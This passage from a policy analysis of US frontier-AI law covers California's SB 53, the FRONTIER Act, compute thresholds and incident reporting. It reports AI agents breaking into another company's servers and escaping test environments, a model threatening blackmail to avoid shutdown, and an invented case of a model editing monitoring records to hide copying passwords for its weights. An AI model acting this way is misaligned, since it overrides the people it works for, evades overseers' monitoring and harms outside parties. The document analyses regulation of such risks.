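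Because the three states' laws are similar, they have most of the same gaps. Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, none of the laws will require an outsider to check whether a developer has followed its framework.

### Enforcement so far

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about six months after California's AI safety law, SB 53, took effect. State officials said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for a report, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Under SB 53, losing control of a model is a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, and the attack caused neither. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Pho that settling for the narrower law had been a mistake. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks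 for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

The clearest public accusation under SB 53 concerns the duty of developers to follow their own frameworks. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that the Midas Project, the watchdog group that had criticized existing transparency laws, accused OpenAI of breaking the law at least three times in 2026. OpenAI published its framework in May. In it, the company undertook to assess each new model for four kinds of danger:

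- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

The company was to give the model a risk tier from one to three for each danger, and the tier would determine which precautions it took. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It did not give a tier for any of the four dangers in the documents it published with these models.

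OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It had tested the models under an older internal policy, the Preparedness Framework, and had rated Astra's hacking ability "critical", the policy's highest level. This is a reasonable defense for cyberattacks, if a regulator accepts one company rating in place of another. It doesn't work for loss of control, the danger that the summer's events made most urgent, because, according to the Midas Project, the framework has no such category.

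The Midas Project cannot take the matter to court, since only the attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. If he proved three violations, OpenAI would owe at most $3 million. For a company with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for a large developer, that would be 0.6 percent of annual revenue. For OpenAI it would be a much smaller share, so the bad publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

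Attorney General Rob Bonta has sued OpenAI, but on other grounds. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack and, at the end of September, served OpenAI with a subpoena, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). He filed the suit on November 16. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, both much older than SB 53. Bonta argues that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous in a flawed environment, failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its precautions. He wants a court to impose penalties and order the company to stop the dangerous testing.

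OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, replied that every major AI lab had identified the same problem and that Bonta appeared to be singling out one company (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). The court has yet to test Bonta's allegations, but OpenAI told his office during the investigation that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing. Bonta says the company refused to give details of all the incidents and answered his subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

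If SB 53 had required reports of every loss of control, the Office of Emergency Services might have learned of many of the 80 cases sooner. Its staff would also have had to separate minor failures from serious ones, a problem Ziosi raises about incident reports in general.

### How xAI complies while disclosing little

A developer can also obey SB 53 without disclosing much. Bullock's example is xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. Musk has often warned that superintelligent AI could threaten human existence, yet xAI's framework describes the company's precautions only briefly and in general terms. Bullock considers the framework legally sufficient but well below what xAI's competitors publish.

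This is possible because SB 53 lists the topics a framework must address but sets no minimum standard for how well it addresses them. A company has to say how it protects its model weights, but the law does not specify how strong that protection must be or how much detail the company must give for outsiders to judge it. "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are," Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Fortune.

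Because developers must follow their own frameworks, those that write specific ones take on more legal risk than those that write vague ones. OpenAI promised risk tiers in four named categories, so a watchdog could compare the promise with what the company published. If a company promises only to take appropriate measures, almost any conduct will satisfy the promise. Many developers still write detailed frameworks, perhaps because customers and employees value them, but SB 53 gives them little reason to do so.

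Bullock argues that states will struggle to fix this:

- **California.** SB 53 gives officials no realistic way to make xAI match its competitors.
- **New York.** The Department of Financial Services can write some rules under the RAISE Act. But it is a financial regulator on the other side of the country from most of the companies, and Bullock expects practical and constitutional limits on how closely it can supervise them.
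- **Illinois.** Auditors will have to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but the law does not give any agency explicit power to define those terms. Developers choose and pay their auditors, so Bullock expects auditors to compete by being undemanding.

He would give the job to the Commerce Department, which has long experience writing complicated rules. The Great American AI Act would let the department set a minimum quality for frameworks.

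The argument is convincing for Illinois and New York, which would regulate companies based mainly in another state. It is weaker for California, where many of the largest developers have their headquarters and the legislature could amend SB 53 to require more detail. Ziosi also treats the level of detail in frameworks as something California has yet to decide as it carries out the law. Since Bullock wrote in July, Newsom has signed two more laws that give the state some of the oversight tools it lacked. SB 813 sets up independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess whether AI systems are safe. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Neither law imposes a general audit requirement on frontier developers.

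### California's proposals of November 2026

In September, Newsom rejected a tougher AI bill and instead ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans with help from outside experts. The four advisers included Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who studies how law can govern AI, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office. Newsom released the results in Washington on November 18.

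The recommendations go well beyond disclosure. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), California would:

- set baseline safety standards itself instead of leaving them to companies
- require independent testing while a company trains, develops and deploys a model
- require more incident reports
- require developers to have a verified plan for containing or shutting down their models, and let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency
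- gain the power to limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input

The shutdown power would apply if a company refused to contain a system that had gone wrong (Johnson, 2026, *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

Together, these proposals would address most of the weaknesses that SB 53 showed in its first year. A state standard could require xAI to explain its precautions properly, and a wider duty to report could cover an attack like the one on Hugging Face. But in the governor's summary, the baseline standards apply to "all AI companies", which could include many small firms that SB 53 doesn't cover. If lawmakers took that phrase literally, the cost to start-ups would be a much stronger objection to the new standards than it is to SB 53.

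None of this is binding yet. The legislature would have to pass the main proposals, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly, according to Newsroom America's *Leaders Back Newsom's AI Safety Framework as Becerra Vows Action in January* (2026). The article quotes only supporters of the plan and draws on material from Newsom's office, so it is a poor guide to how much opposition Becerra will face. One supporter, Bullock, called the recommendations "excellent" despite having doubted in July that states could run such programs well. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing frontier models, urged Newsom to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting.

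Newsom also asked Congress and Trump to adopt California's approach or use it as a federal floor (Newsroom America's *Newsom Unveils Plan for Emergency AI Shutdown Powers and Mandatory Safety Standards* (2026)). Many people expect him to run for president, which gives him a reason to draw a contrast with Trump and makes Republicans in Washington less likely to accept his plan.

### The June 2026 executive order

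On June 2, 2026, Trump signed an executive order on testing frontier models. He had canceled a signing planned for May 21 because he disliked the text, and told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the American lead over China, according to Newsday. The signed order allows the government 30 days to review a model, down from 90 in the earlier version, a change that Politico described as a victory for the industry (Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026)).

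Under the order, federal agencies ask developers for early access to their most powerful models. A company that agrees can give the government access for up to 30 days before the planned release, according to AFP's *Trump signs AI order giving government access to powerful models* (2026). The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive computer systems, leads the testing. It tests how well a model can attack computers, the ability that had alarmed officials when Anthropic announced Mythos.

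The NSA is well qualified for this because its own staff break into foreign networks and can judge whether a model offers attackers anything new. But the program tests only hacking ability, so it would not show whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or whether the developer could keep control of it during training. The test also comes late, just before release, whereas the attack on Hugging Face happened during internal testing.

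The administration then wrote a framework for how the reviews would work, but kept it confidential. On September 9, a coalition of 28 organizations, ranging from Public Citizen on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish it in Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026). They accepted that some details might have to stay secret for national security reasons, but wanted to see the standards, the requirements and how the process works.

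Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether a model that went through the process met a demanding standard or a trivial one. The coalition also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could put smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Members of Congress need the framework too, because several are trying to write federal testing into law and could learn from how the voluntary version has worked. The case for publishing the rules is therefore strong, even if the NSA has good reason to keep individual test results secret, since a list of the flaws that a model can exploit would be useful to attackers.

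### The September accord and broken promises

In late September, Trump and AI executives publicly signed an accord, adding a second voluntary arrangement to the one under the June order. Because the accord is voluntary, a company that breaks its commitments does not break the law merely by doing so.

If a company breaks a public promise, a state attorney general can still argue that it deceived people. Bonta makes a similar argument about OpenAI's assurances that it tested its models under strict control. This argument works only for promises that the public has heard, so it offers little help with commitments made under a confidential framework.

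The administration can also pressure a company through laws written for other purposes. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, officials used export controls to bar Anthropic from letting foreign nationals use its Fable 5 model. Bullock writes that, in practice, Anthropic had to withdraw the model from the public and had no formal chance to contest the decision first. Any developer considering whether to refuse the government early access would remember this episode, even though it did not involve a broken promise. The arrangements are therefore perhaps less voluntary in practice than they are in law.

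### What no one requires

As of early December 2026, no American AI law in force requires a frontier developer to do any of the following, and a voluntary agreement cannot compel it:

- **Meet a safety standard set by someone else.** California makes large developers follow a framework, but they write it themselves.
- **Undergo an independent audit.** Illinois will require one each year from 2028.
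- **Submit a model for government testing before release.** Under the June order, agencies can only ask.
- **Report a loss of control that injures no one.** This remains true even if a company's agents break into another company's servers.
- **Hold back a dangerous model.** A large developer in California has to do so only if its own framework commits it to that.
- **Keep a verified means of shutting a model down.** California's November recommendations would add this duty.
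- **Limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.** Large developers must send California summaries of the risks they find in using their models internally, but they can continue whatever those summaries contain.

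## Which models and companies should the rules cover?

Congress has to decide who will owe these duties before it can impose any of them. In the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify*, Singer and colleagues list this among the first choices California faces in carrying out SB 53, and expect it to shape how the state manages AI risk for years. In Washington, the FRONTIER Act and the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), both start with training compute, the amount of computation a developer used to train a model, and set the threshold at 10²⁶ arithmetic operations.

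### How a compute threshold works

A model learns by adjusting its weights as it processes text. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word). Training a model with one trillion weights, all used for every token, on 17 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or 1.02 × 10²⁶, which is just over the threshold.

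Developers have to book the chips in advance, so they know roughly whether the law will apply to them without asking an official. The threshold also spares small organizations, because reaching it is expensive. If a chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second and rents for $2 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would take about 69 million chip-hours and cost about $140 million.

Legislators didn't explain in either bill why they chose 10²⁶. They probably copied the number from President Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later revoked. The order used it to decide which developers had to report to the government.

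### The FRONTIER Act's tiers

The text of the FRONTIER Act on Representative Trahan's website defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. The count includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other substantial changes after the original training run. Otherwise, a developer could avoid the definition by stopping the original run just below the threshold and finishing the training separately.

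Any company that has trained such a model, or started to, is a frontier developer. To enter either of two higher tiers, a company must meet tests for both revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months. Companies in each tier also have the duties of the tiers below it.

| Tier | Revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Transparency reports and incident reports |
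| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | A frontier AI framework, a yearly compliance audit and registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed IVO |

The bill names no companies, so anyone assigning them to tiers has to judge by their size. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta probably belong in the top tier, and so do Microsoft, Amazon and xAI if they have trained a model above the compute line. The revenue test counts all of a company's income and that of its affiliates, so Google and Meta would pass it on advertising revenue alone. A well-funded challenger such as the French company Mistral would fit the middle tier, but only if it has crossed the compute line. The bottom tier is for a company that has paid for one or two very large training runs and little else.

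These tests would cover different companies from California's, which depends only on whether revenue passed $500 million in the previous year. A developer that earns $200 million a year and spends $1 billion on AI would be large under the FRONTIER Act but not under SB 53. However, because the federal bill requires both revenue and spending, a lab could spend $20 billion without selling anything and stay in the bottom tier. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, is a smaller example of such a lab. It raised about $3 billion within a year without a product on sale. A company like that may pose as much risk as one with customers, so the revenue test is hard to justify at this level of spending.

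### Does 10²⁶ still mark the frontier?

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed information that casts doubt on the compute threshold. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic later clarified that this count includes the training that follows the initial stage, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The FRONTIER Act counts later training too, so most of Anthropic's 2026 models would fall outside the bill's definition of a frontier model.

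Anthropic would probably still be a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold of 10²⁶ operations is enough. In a forum reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov offered an outsider's guess that the Claude models Mythos and Fable had probably used more operations than that, and that several versions of Opus had used fewer.

But most of the duties depend on the model as well as the company. A developer has to publish transparency reports only for frontier models and report only incidents that involve them, and its framework has to cover only its frontier models. If Nesov is right, Anthropic would have to publish a report on Mythos but not on another Opus model below the threshold, however capable it was.

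The count also leaves out some of the computation behind a model. Developers often train a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, a method called distillation. The bill counts the smaller model's own training but does not mention the computation that went into the larger one. It addresses distillation only in its section on emergency orders, which would extend an order against one model to later models trained substantially on that model's outputs. The bill also does not count the computation a finished model uses to work through a problem, although more computation at this stage often produces better answers.

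States could not easily fill these gaps. The bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers involving outside audits, incident reporting or disclosure about catastrophic risk. Because this restriction applies to models of any size, a state could not newly require a safety report on a model that the federal law had left out.

### A threshold that can only rise

The mismatch will grow as training becomes more efficient. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. If that continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6ᵗ operations after *t* years. The costs below use the same chip and rental price as before.

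| Time from now | Operations needed | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10²⁶ | $140 million |
| One year | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | $23 million |
| Two years | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | $4 million |

The real decline may be slower because many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones (Davidson 2026, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*). In Davidson's hypothetical example, a new design makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a run 100,000 times larger 4 times as efficient. A developer trying to reproduce a capability with far less computation might therefore gain less than the sixfold figure implies. But even if efficiency only tripled each year, the capability would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations after two years, roughly a ninth of the threshold.

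Section 3(f) of the bill as introduced would require the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years. The Under Secretary would have to set them to cover the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude the others, taking advances in efficiency into account. But the section authorizes only increases, so the Under Secretary could not lower the thresholds in response to those advances.

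Suppose that in two years a start-up spends $4 million on a model that is as good at hacking as one that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. Even if the Under Secretary concluded that the model presents a catastrophic risk, he or she could not bring it under the law unless Congress amended the statute.

It is reasonable to let officials raise the thresholds but not lower them. As chips get cheaper, more companies will cross the 10²⁶ compute threshold with ordinary models, and officials need a way to exempt those companies. Congress may also not want an agency to extend its own authority to small firms. But the revenue and spending tests already shield small firms from the most expensive duties, so a lower compute threshold would require little more of them than filing a report with each model and disclosing serious incidents.

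The Risk Evaluation Act allows changes in either direction but makes them difficult. The Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it, which is about as hard as passing a new law. Congress could instead let officials lower the threshold by regulation, after public comment and subject to court review, down to a set minimum, perhaps 10²⁴.

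### Other ways to draw the line

Lawmakers care about what a model can do, so the most direct approach is to test for it. A law could cover any model that completes a simulated network attack like the one the UK's AI Security Institute gave Mythos, or that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. Such a law would cover a capable model even if its developer trained it with little compute. But someone would have to test every model to find out which ones the law covers. The result also depends on how hard the tester tries, and a developer that wants to avoid regulation has a reason not to try hard. A capability test would work better if only models above a low compute threshold had to be tested. The results would then determine which duties apply.

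Company scientists have proposed using pretraining loss to set voluntary limits on the pace of development, though not to decide which models the law covers. Pretraining loss measures how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training, and a lower loss means better predictions. Kaplan reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in November 2026 that each lab set limits based partly on loss and stay within them until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss has an advantage over compute because it reflects improvements from more efficient methods. But it does not measure what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so a law based on loss alone could miss much of what makes a model dangerous.

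Spending is easier to audit than either. The FRONTIER Act uses it to sort developers only after they have crossed the compute threshold. Congress could remove that threshold for the developers that spend the most and cover all of their general-purpose models. Anthropic would then have to report on its efficient models as well as its largest ones.

A company's total effort may also be a better guide to where it is heading than its largest training run. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, models software progress as proportional to (research labor)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45, where R&D compute is the computation a company spends on testing ideas. In this model, a company that doubled its R&D compute and kept its research labor constant would progress about 37 percent faster, since 2^0.45 ≈ 1.37. The computation counted for a finished model excludes experiments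 with other models. Tadepalli concludes that the evidence favors rules restricting R&D compute, which goes well beyond deciding whom a law should cover, but his reasoning also supports looking at the whole company when making that decision.

A spending test would miss a small company that cheaply reproduces a dangerous capability, but Congress could let officials designate such cases individually. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure, and lets the European Commission designate models trained with less computation too. But an official could use this power to punish a particular company, which might have no more chance to object beforehand than Anthropic had over Fable 5. Congress could reduce this danger by requiring published criteria, written reasons and a right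 of appeal.

Rules that cover the companies that spend the most, and let officials designate the occasional outlier, would leave fewer gaps than a fixed compute threshold. They would also create more work for officials and leave some smaller developers less sure whether they are covered.

### Open-weight and foreign models

The FRONTIER Act has no exemption for open-weight models. Publishing a model's weights counts as deploying it, and a developer that releases the weights of an existing model may have to publish a new transparency report. The Risk Evaluation Act's definition of deployment expressly includes open-source release.

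The bills are less clear about people who download a model and change it. The FRONTIER Act adds the computation used in the original training run to that of any later fine-tuning. Read literally, a university that spent a few thousand dollars adapting an open-weight frontier model might count as having trained a frontier model itself. It would then have to file transparency and incident reports, but would not need a framework or an audit. The Risk Evaluation Act would be stricter if the university's changes were substantial. That bill has no revenue or spending test, so the university would have to take part in the federal testing program before releasing its version or face a fine of at least $1 million a day. Congress could avoid this by covering people who modify a model only if they add computation equal to at least a set share of the original.

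The FRONTIER Act does not exempt foreign companies. It applies to any frontier developer "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which would probably include a Chinese company that sells Americans access to its model. Collecting a penalty from a company with no American assets would be difficult. If an American cloud provider hosts a Chinese open-weight model, the bill's reporting duties fall on the Chinese developer, not the host.

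Many such models may also fall below the compute threshold. The best open-weight developers are four to seven months behind the leaders in hacking ability. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, a developer that far behind would need between 3.5 × 10²⁵ and 5.5 × 10²⁵ operations to match a model that took 10²⁶. A lower threshold would cover these models on paper, but a foreign developer could ignore the law. To reach such a developer, Congress would also need to put duties on the American companies that host or sell its models.

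## What should developers have to publish and report?

The lightest duty Congress could place on frontier developers is to disclose what they are doing. Anthropic proposed a disclosure requirement in 2025 as an alternative to the moratorium, and disclosure is now the part of the FRONTIER Act that would apply to every frontier developer.

### Transparency instead of a moratorium

In June 2025, while the Senate was considering the ten-year ban, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued against it in a New York Times article, *Anthropic C.E.O.: Don't Let A.I. Companies off the Hook*. He thought the ban was far too blunt for a technology that might transform the world within two years. He described an experiment in which one of Anthropic's models had threatened to reveal a user's affair unless the user dropped a plan to shut it down. Anthropic had published that result voluntarily, but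 Amodei feared companies would have less reason to be open as their models became more powerful. He wanted a federal law requiring frontier developers to publish their testing policies and the steps they took to make each model safe before release. He also accepted that such a law could replace state laws.

In July, days after the Senate rejected the moratorium, Anthropic set out the idea in more detail in *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI*. The proposal covered only large developers, with suggested cutoffs of about $100 million in annual revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on research or capital. These developers would have to publish a safety framework and a report on each major model. Lying about compliance would be illegal, partly so that existing whistleblower laws would protect an employee who exposed the lie. Anthropic already published both kinds of document, so the proposal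 would have required less change from it than from rivals that published little.

Anthropic's proposal did not require companies to report accidents, so a company could have complied without telling anyone that its agents had broken into another company's servers. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers incidents as well as plans, two days after OpenAI admitted to such a break-in.

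### What the public would see

Most of the bill's disclosure duties are in section 4. Under the bill's text, a large frontier developer would have to publish a frontier AI framework within a year of enactment, or within 90 days of reaching that tier if that is later. The framework has to explain how the company:

- sets the thresholds at which it considers a model's abilities potentially catastrophic, and tests models against them
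- uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally
- has third parties assess the risks and the precautions
- protects unreleased model weights
- detects and responds to critical safety incidents
- makes sure its own staff follow the framework

The developer would also have to follow its own framework, as California already requires. Unlike California's law, the bill would have the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security set minimum requirements for frameworks. This could prevent a company from complying with a few vague pages, as xAI has done in California.

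A developer could still weaken its framework without advance notice or approval, but it would have to publish a justification within 30 days after a material change. If a new model crossed one of a company's risk thresholds, the company could raise the threshold, release the model and explain the change up to 30 days later, as long as the new framework met the federal minimum.

Every frontier developer would also have to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report would cover the model's intended uses, restrictions, languages and types of output, along with the results of any catastrophic risk assessment done under the developer's framework. But developers in the lowest tier don't need a framework, so their reports could say almost nothing about danger. Congress could fix this by requiring a basic risk assessment from every frontier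 developer.

The bill forbids knowingly false or misleading statements in a transparency report, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. If a company gives customers a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, it can delay publishing the report but must send it to the Under Secretary at once.

Developers could black out parts of what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, risk-prevention methods, public safety or national security. They would have to describe and justify each redaction, keep the redacted material for five years and send the Under Secretary an unredacted copy. Officials can formally challenge a redaction as too broad in the assessments that licensed auditors write under section 5, but section 4 has no such procedure. A member of the public who suspected a company of hiding embarrassing test results would have to rely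 on the Under Secretary to notice.

### What only officials would see

Large frontier developers would also send the Under Secretary a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models. These summaries would be due every three months unless the two sides agreed on another reasonable schedule.

All frontier developers would have to report critical safety incidents. The bill defines four kinds:

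- unauthorized access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true
- loss of control of a model
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Unlike California's definition, the federal one counts a loss of control even if no one is hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace* (2026), a commentary from the Canary Institute, interprets the definition as covering any model that breaks out of its test environment. If that is right, and the models involved were above the compute threshold, OpenAI would have had to file a report when its staff first saw agents reaching the internet without permission, weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. But the bill doesn't define "loss of control", and a company could argue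 that it had not lost control of agents it could still switch off. The institute wants the sponsors to add a definition.

A developer has 72 hours to report an incident after learning enough to reasonably believe that it has occurred. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency. State attorneys general could also choose to receive the incident reports and the quarterly summaries. In a fact sheet on the June draft, which had a similar arrangement, Lori Trahan's office (2026) said that sharing enforcement with the states would keep the federal government from becoming "a single point of failure".

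The public would learn much less. Starting in January 2028, the Under Secretary would give Congress and the president a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and a sponsor of the bill, called the OpenAI breakout the kind of incident that "shouldn't stay behind closed doors", according to a release from Lori Trahan's office. Under the bill, officials would learn of such incidents, but no one would have to tell the public which company was involved.

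Another House bill, introduced on June 25, would require developers to report dangerous capabilities, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). This could give officials earlier warning, because a company may discover that a model can design a weapon long before anyone tries to use it to do so. The FRONTIER Act covers such discoveries only indirectly, through the quarterly summaries and transparency reports.

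### Registration and penalties

A large frontier developer would have to register with the Under Secretary and pay a fee before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model. A privately held company would have to name everyone who owns at least 5 percent of it or has in the past five years. For a publicly traded company, the threshold would be 50 percent. The Under Secretary would publish a list of registered companies but could not reject a complete filing, so registration would not be a license. A company that failed to register would face a penalty of $10,000 a day.

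Breaking the other rules in section 4 would cost up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a new violation. A developer that left a required risk assessment out of a transparency report for 100 days could owe up to $100 million, far more than the $3 million at stake for OpenAI under California's law. The U.S. attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who had opted in, but a federal suit would pause a state's case over the same violations.

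### An invented example

Suppose a company called Alder has trained a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. Over the past three years it has earned $300 million and spent $4 billion on AI, which makes it a large frontier developer but not a very large one. Alder hasn't released the model but uses it internally to write code.

On Monday, May 1, 2028, an engineer notices gaps in the records that Alder uses to monitor the model. By 3 p.m. on Tuesday, her team has confirmed that the model edited the records to hide that it had copied passwords for the servers holding its weights.

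The model deceived its developer to get around monitoring, and no one was testing it for deception. Alder still has to decide whether the episode shows materially increased catastrophic risk. It probably does if the model could have used the passwords to copy itself outside the company, but probably would not if the model had only hidden a failed piece of code. A cautious lawyer would also report the episode as a loss of control, a category that requires no finding about risk.

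| Deadline | Who learns | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Wednesday, May 3, 3 p.m. | A law enforcement agency | The incident, but only if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Friday, May 5, 3 p.m. | The Under Secretary | The date, why the incident qualifies, and that it involved internal use |
| No deadline in the bill | State attorneys general who have opted in | The same report |
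| The next quarterly summary | The Under Secretary | Alder's assessment of the risks from its internal use of frontier models |
| 30 days after any material change to Alder's framework | The public | Alder's reasons for the change |
| January 1, 2029 | Congress and the president | Anonymized, aggregated information about incidents |
| The day Alder releases the model, if it ever does | The public | A transparency report with the results of risk assessments |

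If Alder sent its incident report 30 days late, it could owe up to $30 million, a tenth of its revenue over three years. But if it met every deadline and never released the model, its customers might never hear of the incident. Other developers that had trained models in a similar way, and might have the same problem, might not hear of it either.

### Near misses and willful ignorance

In November 2026, Trahan proposed extending the reporting duty to near misses and to incidents that a developer should have known about.

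The second change addresses a weakness in the July text. The 72 hours start only when a company learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has fewer incidents to report. Suppose Alder's monitoring system had raised an alarm on March 20 and the staff on duty had ignored it. Under the July text, Alder could argue that the 72 hours started on May 2. Under a should-have-known rule, an official could reply that a competent company would have investigated in March and the report was more than five weeks late. OpenAI's handling of its June 27 alert raises the same question.

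Reports of near misses are useful because catastrophes are rare. Other developers could learn from near misses such as the failed attempt to pressure a volunteer programmer in the UK test. But OpenAI alone has admitted to more than 80 losses of control, and the number of near misses is presumably higher. If each required a full report within 72 hours, the Under Secretary's staff might spend their time sorting trivial cases. A short monthly summary would make more sense for most near misses.

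### Whistleblowers

All these duties rely on companies to report on themselves, but employees may know what a company left out, as the insiders' accounts of the German wiki suggest.

The FRONTIER Act would let any member of the public, including a company's employee, report an incident to the Under Secretary in confidence. But the Under Secretary would have to review developers' reports and could ignore all others. The bill also would not stop a company from firing an employee who reported an incident. The advocacy group ARI objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that whistleblowers would have no way to report violations. This is slightly overstated, because they could report incidents through the public channel, but it is accurate for other violations, such as a false statement in a transparency report.

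The June draft, the Great American AI Act, protected whistleblowers, but reviewers disagreed about how well. The Canary Institute thought this was the draft's best provision because it covered the whole industry and employees could not sign their rights away. Bullock thought it was seriously defective because it protected only people who reported violations of federal law, whom state laws, including California's, already protect. Bullock's criticism matters more because protecting every employee is of little use if the protection doesn't extend to the problems they need to report.

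Bullock prefers the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill by Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican. It would also protect an employee who tells the appropriate government agency about a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no one has broken a law. Few laws govern how companies develop AI models, so a company can do something very dangerous legally. For example, a researcher might find that a new model gives novices real help in making a pathogen. Her company plans to release the model and has followed its own framework, which sets a higher threshold. The June draft would not have protected her because she has no violation to report, but Grassley's bill would.

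The wording limits employees' ability to use such a law to fight over research decisions or reveal trade secrets, which companies might worry about. The danger has to be specific, so a general warning that AI could kill everyone would probably not qualify. The protection Bullock describes covers disclosures to the government, not the press.

Senator Blackburn's proposal would instead have the Department of Homeland Security set up a way for developers and their employees to report incidents anonymously, according to a summary from her office. Anonymity helps in a large company, but if only six people know about an incident, their employer can probably guess who reported it, so employees would still need protection against retaliation.

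### Does disclosure change what companies do?

Some of the best evidence on how disclosure rules affect safety comes from mining. Since 2010, federal law has required mine owners that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission to include their mines' safety records in those reports. The records were already available on a government website. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with mines whose owners did not have to file. Safety citations fell by 11 percent and injuries by 13 percent, while labor productivity fell by about 0.9 percent. The law apparently made the mines safer, with some loss of productivity, just by making public information more prominent.

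Other results are weaker. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) found that state laws requiring companies to tell people about stolen data cut identity theft from breaches by about 6 percent. In 2003, economists credited hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows with a 20 percent drop in hospital admissions for food poisoning. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) traced much of the apparent benefit to a salmonella outbreak that had inflated admissions before the grades were introduced.

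Disclosure probably worked in mining because injuries are easy to count and compare, so an investor can see which company has the worse safety record. Frontier AI frameworks are long documents with no common measure, and few readers could rank them. The FRONTIER Act would make these frameworks public but keep incident reports confidential, even though incidents are much easier to count and the reports are most likely to put pressure on a company. Congress could change this by having the Under Secretary publish the number and type of incidents at each company, perhaps after a six-month delay and without technical details.

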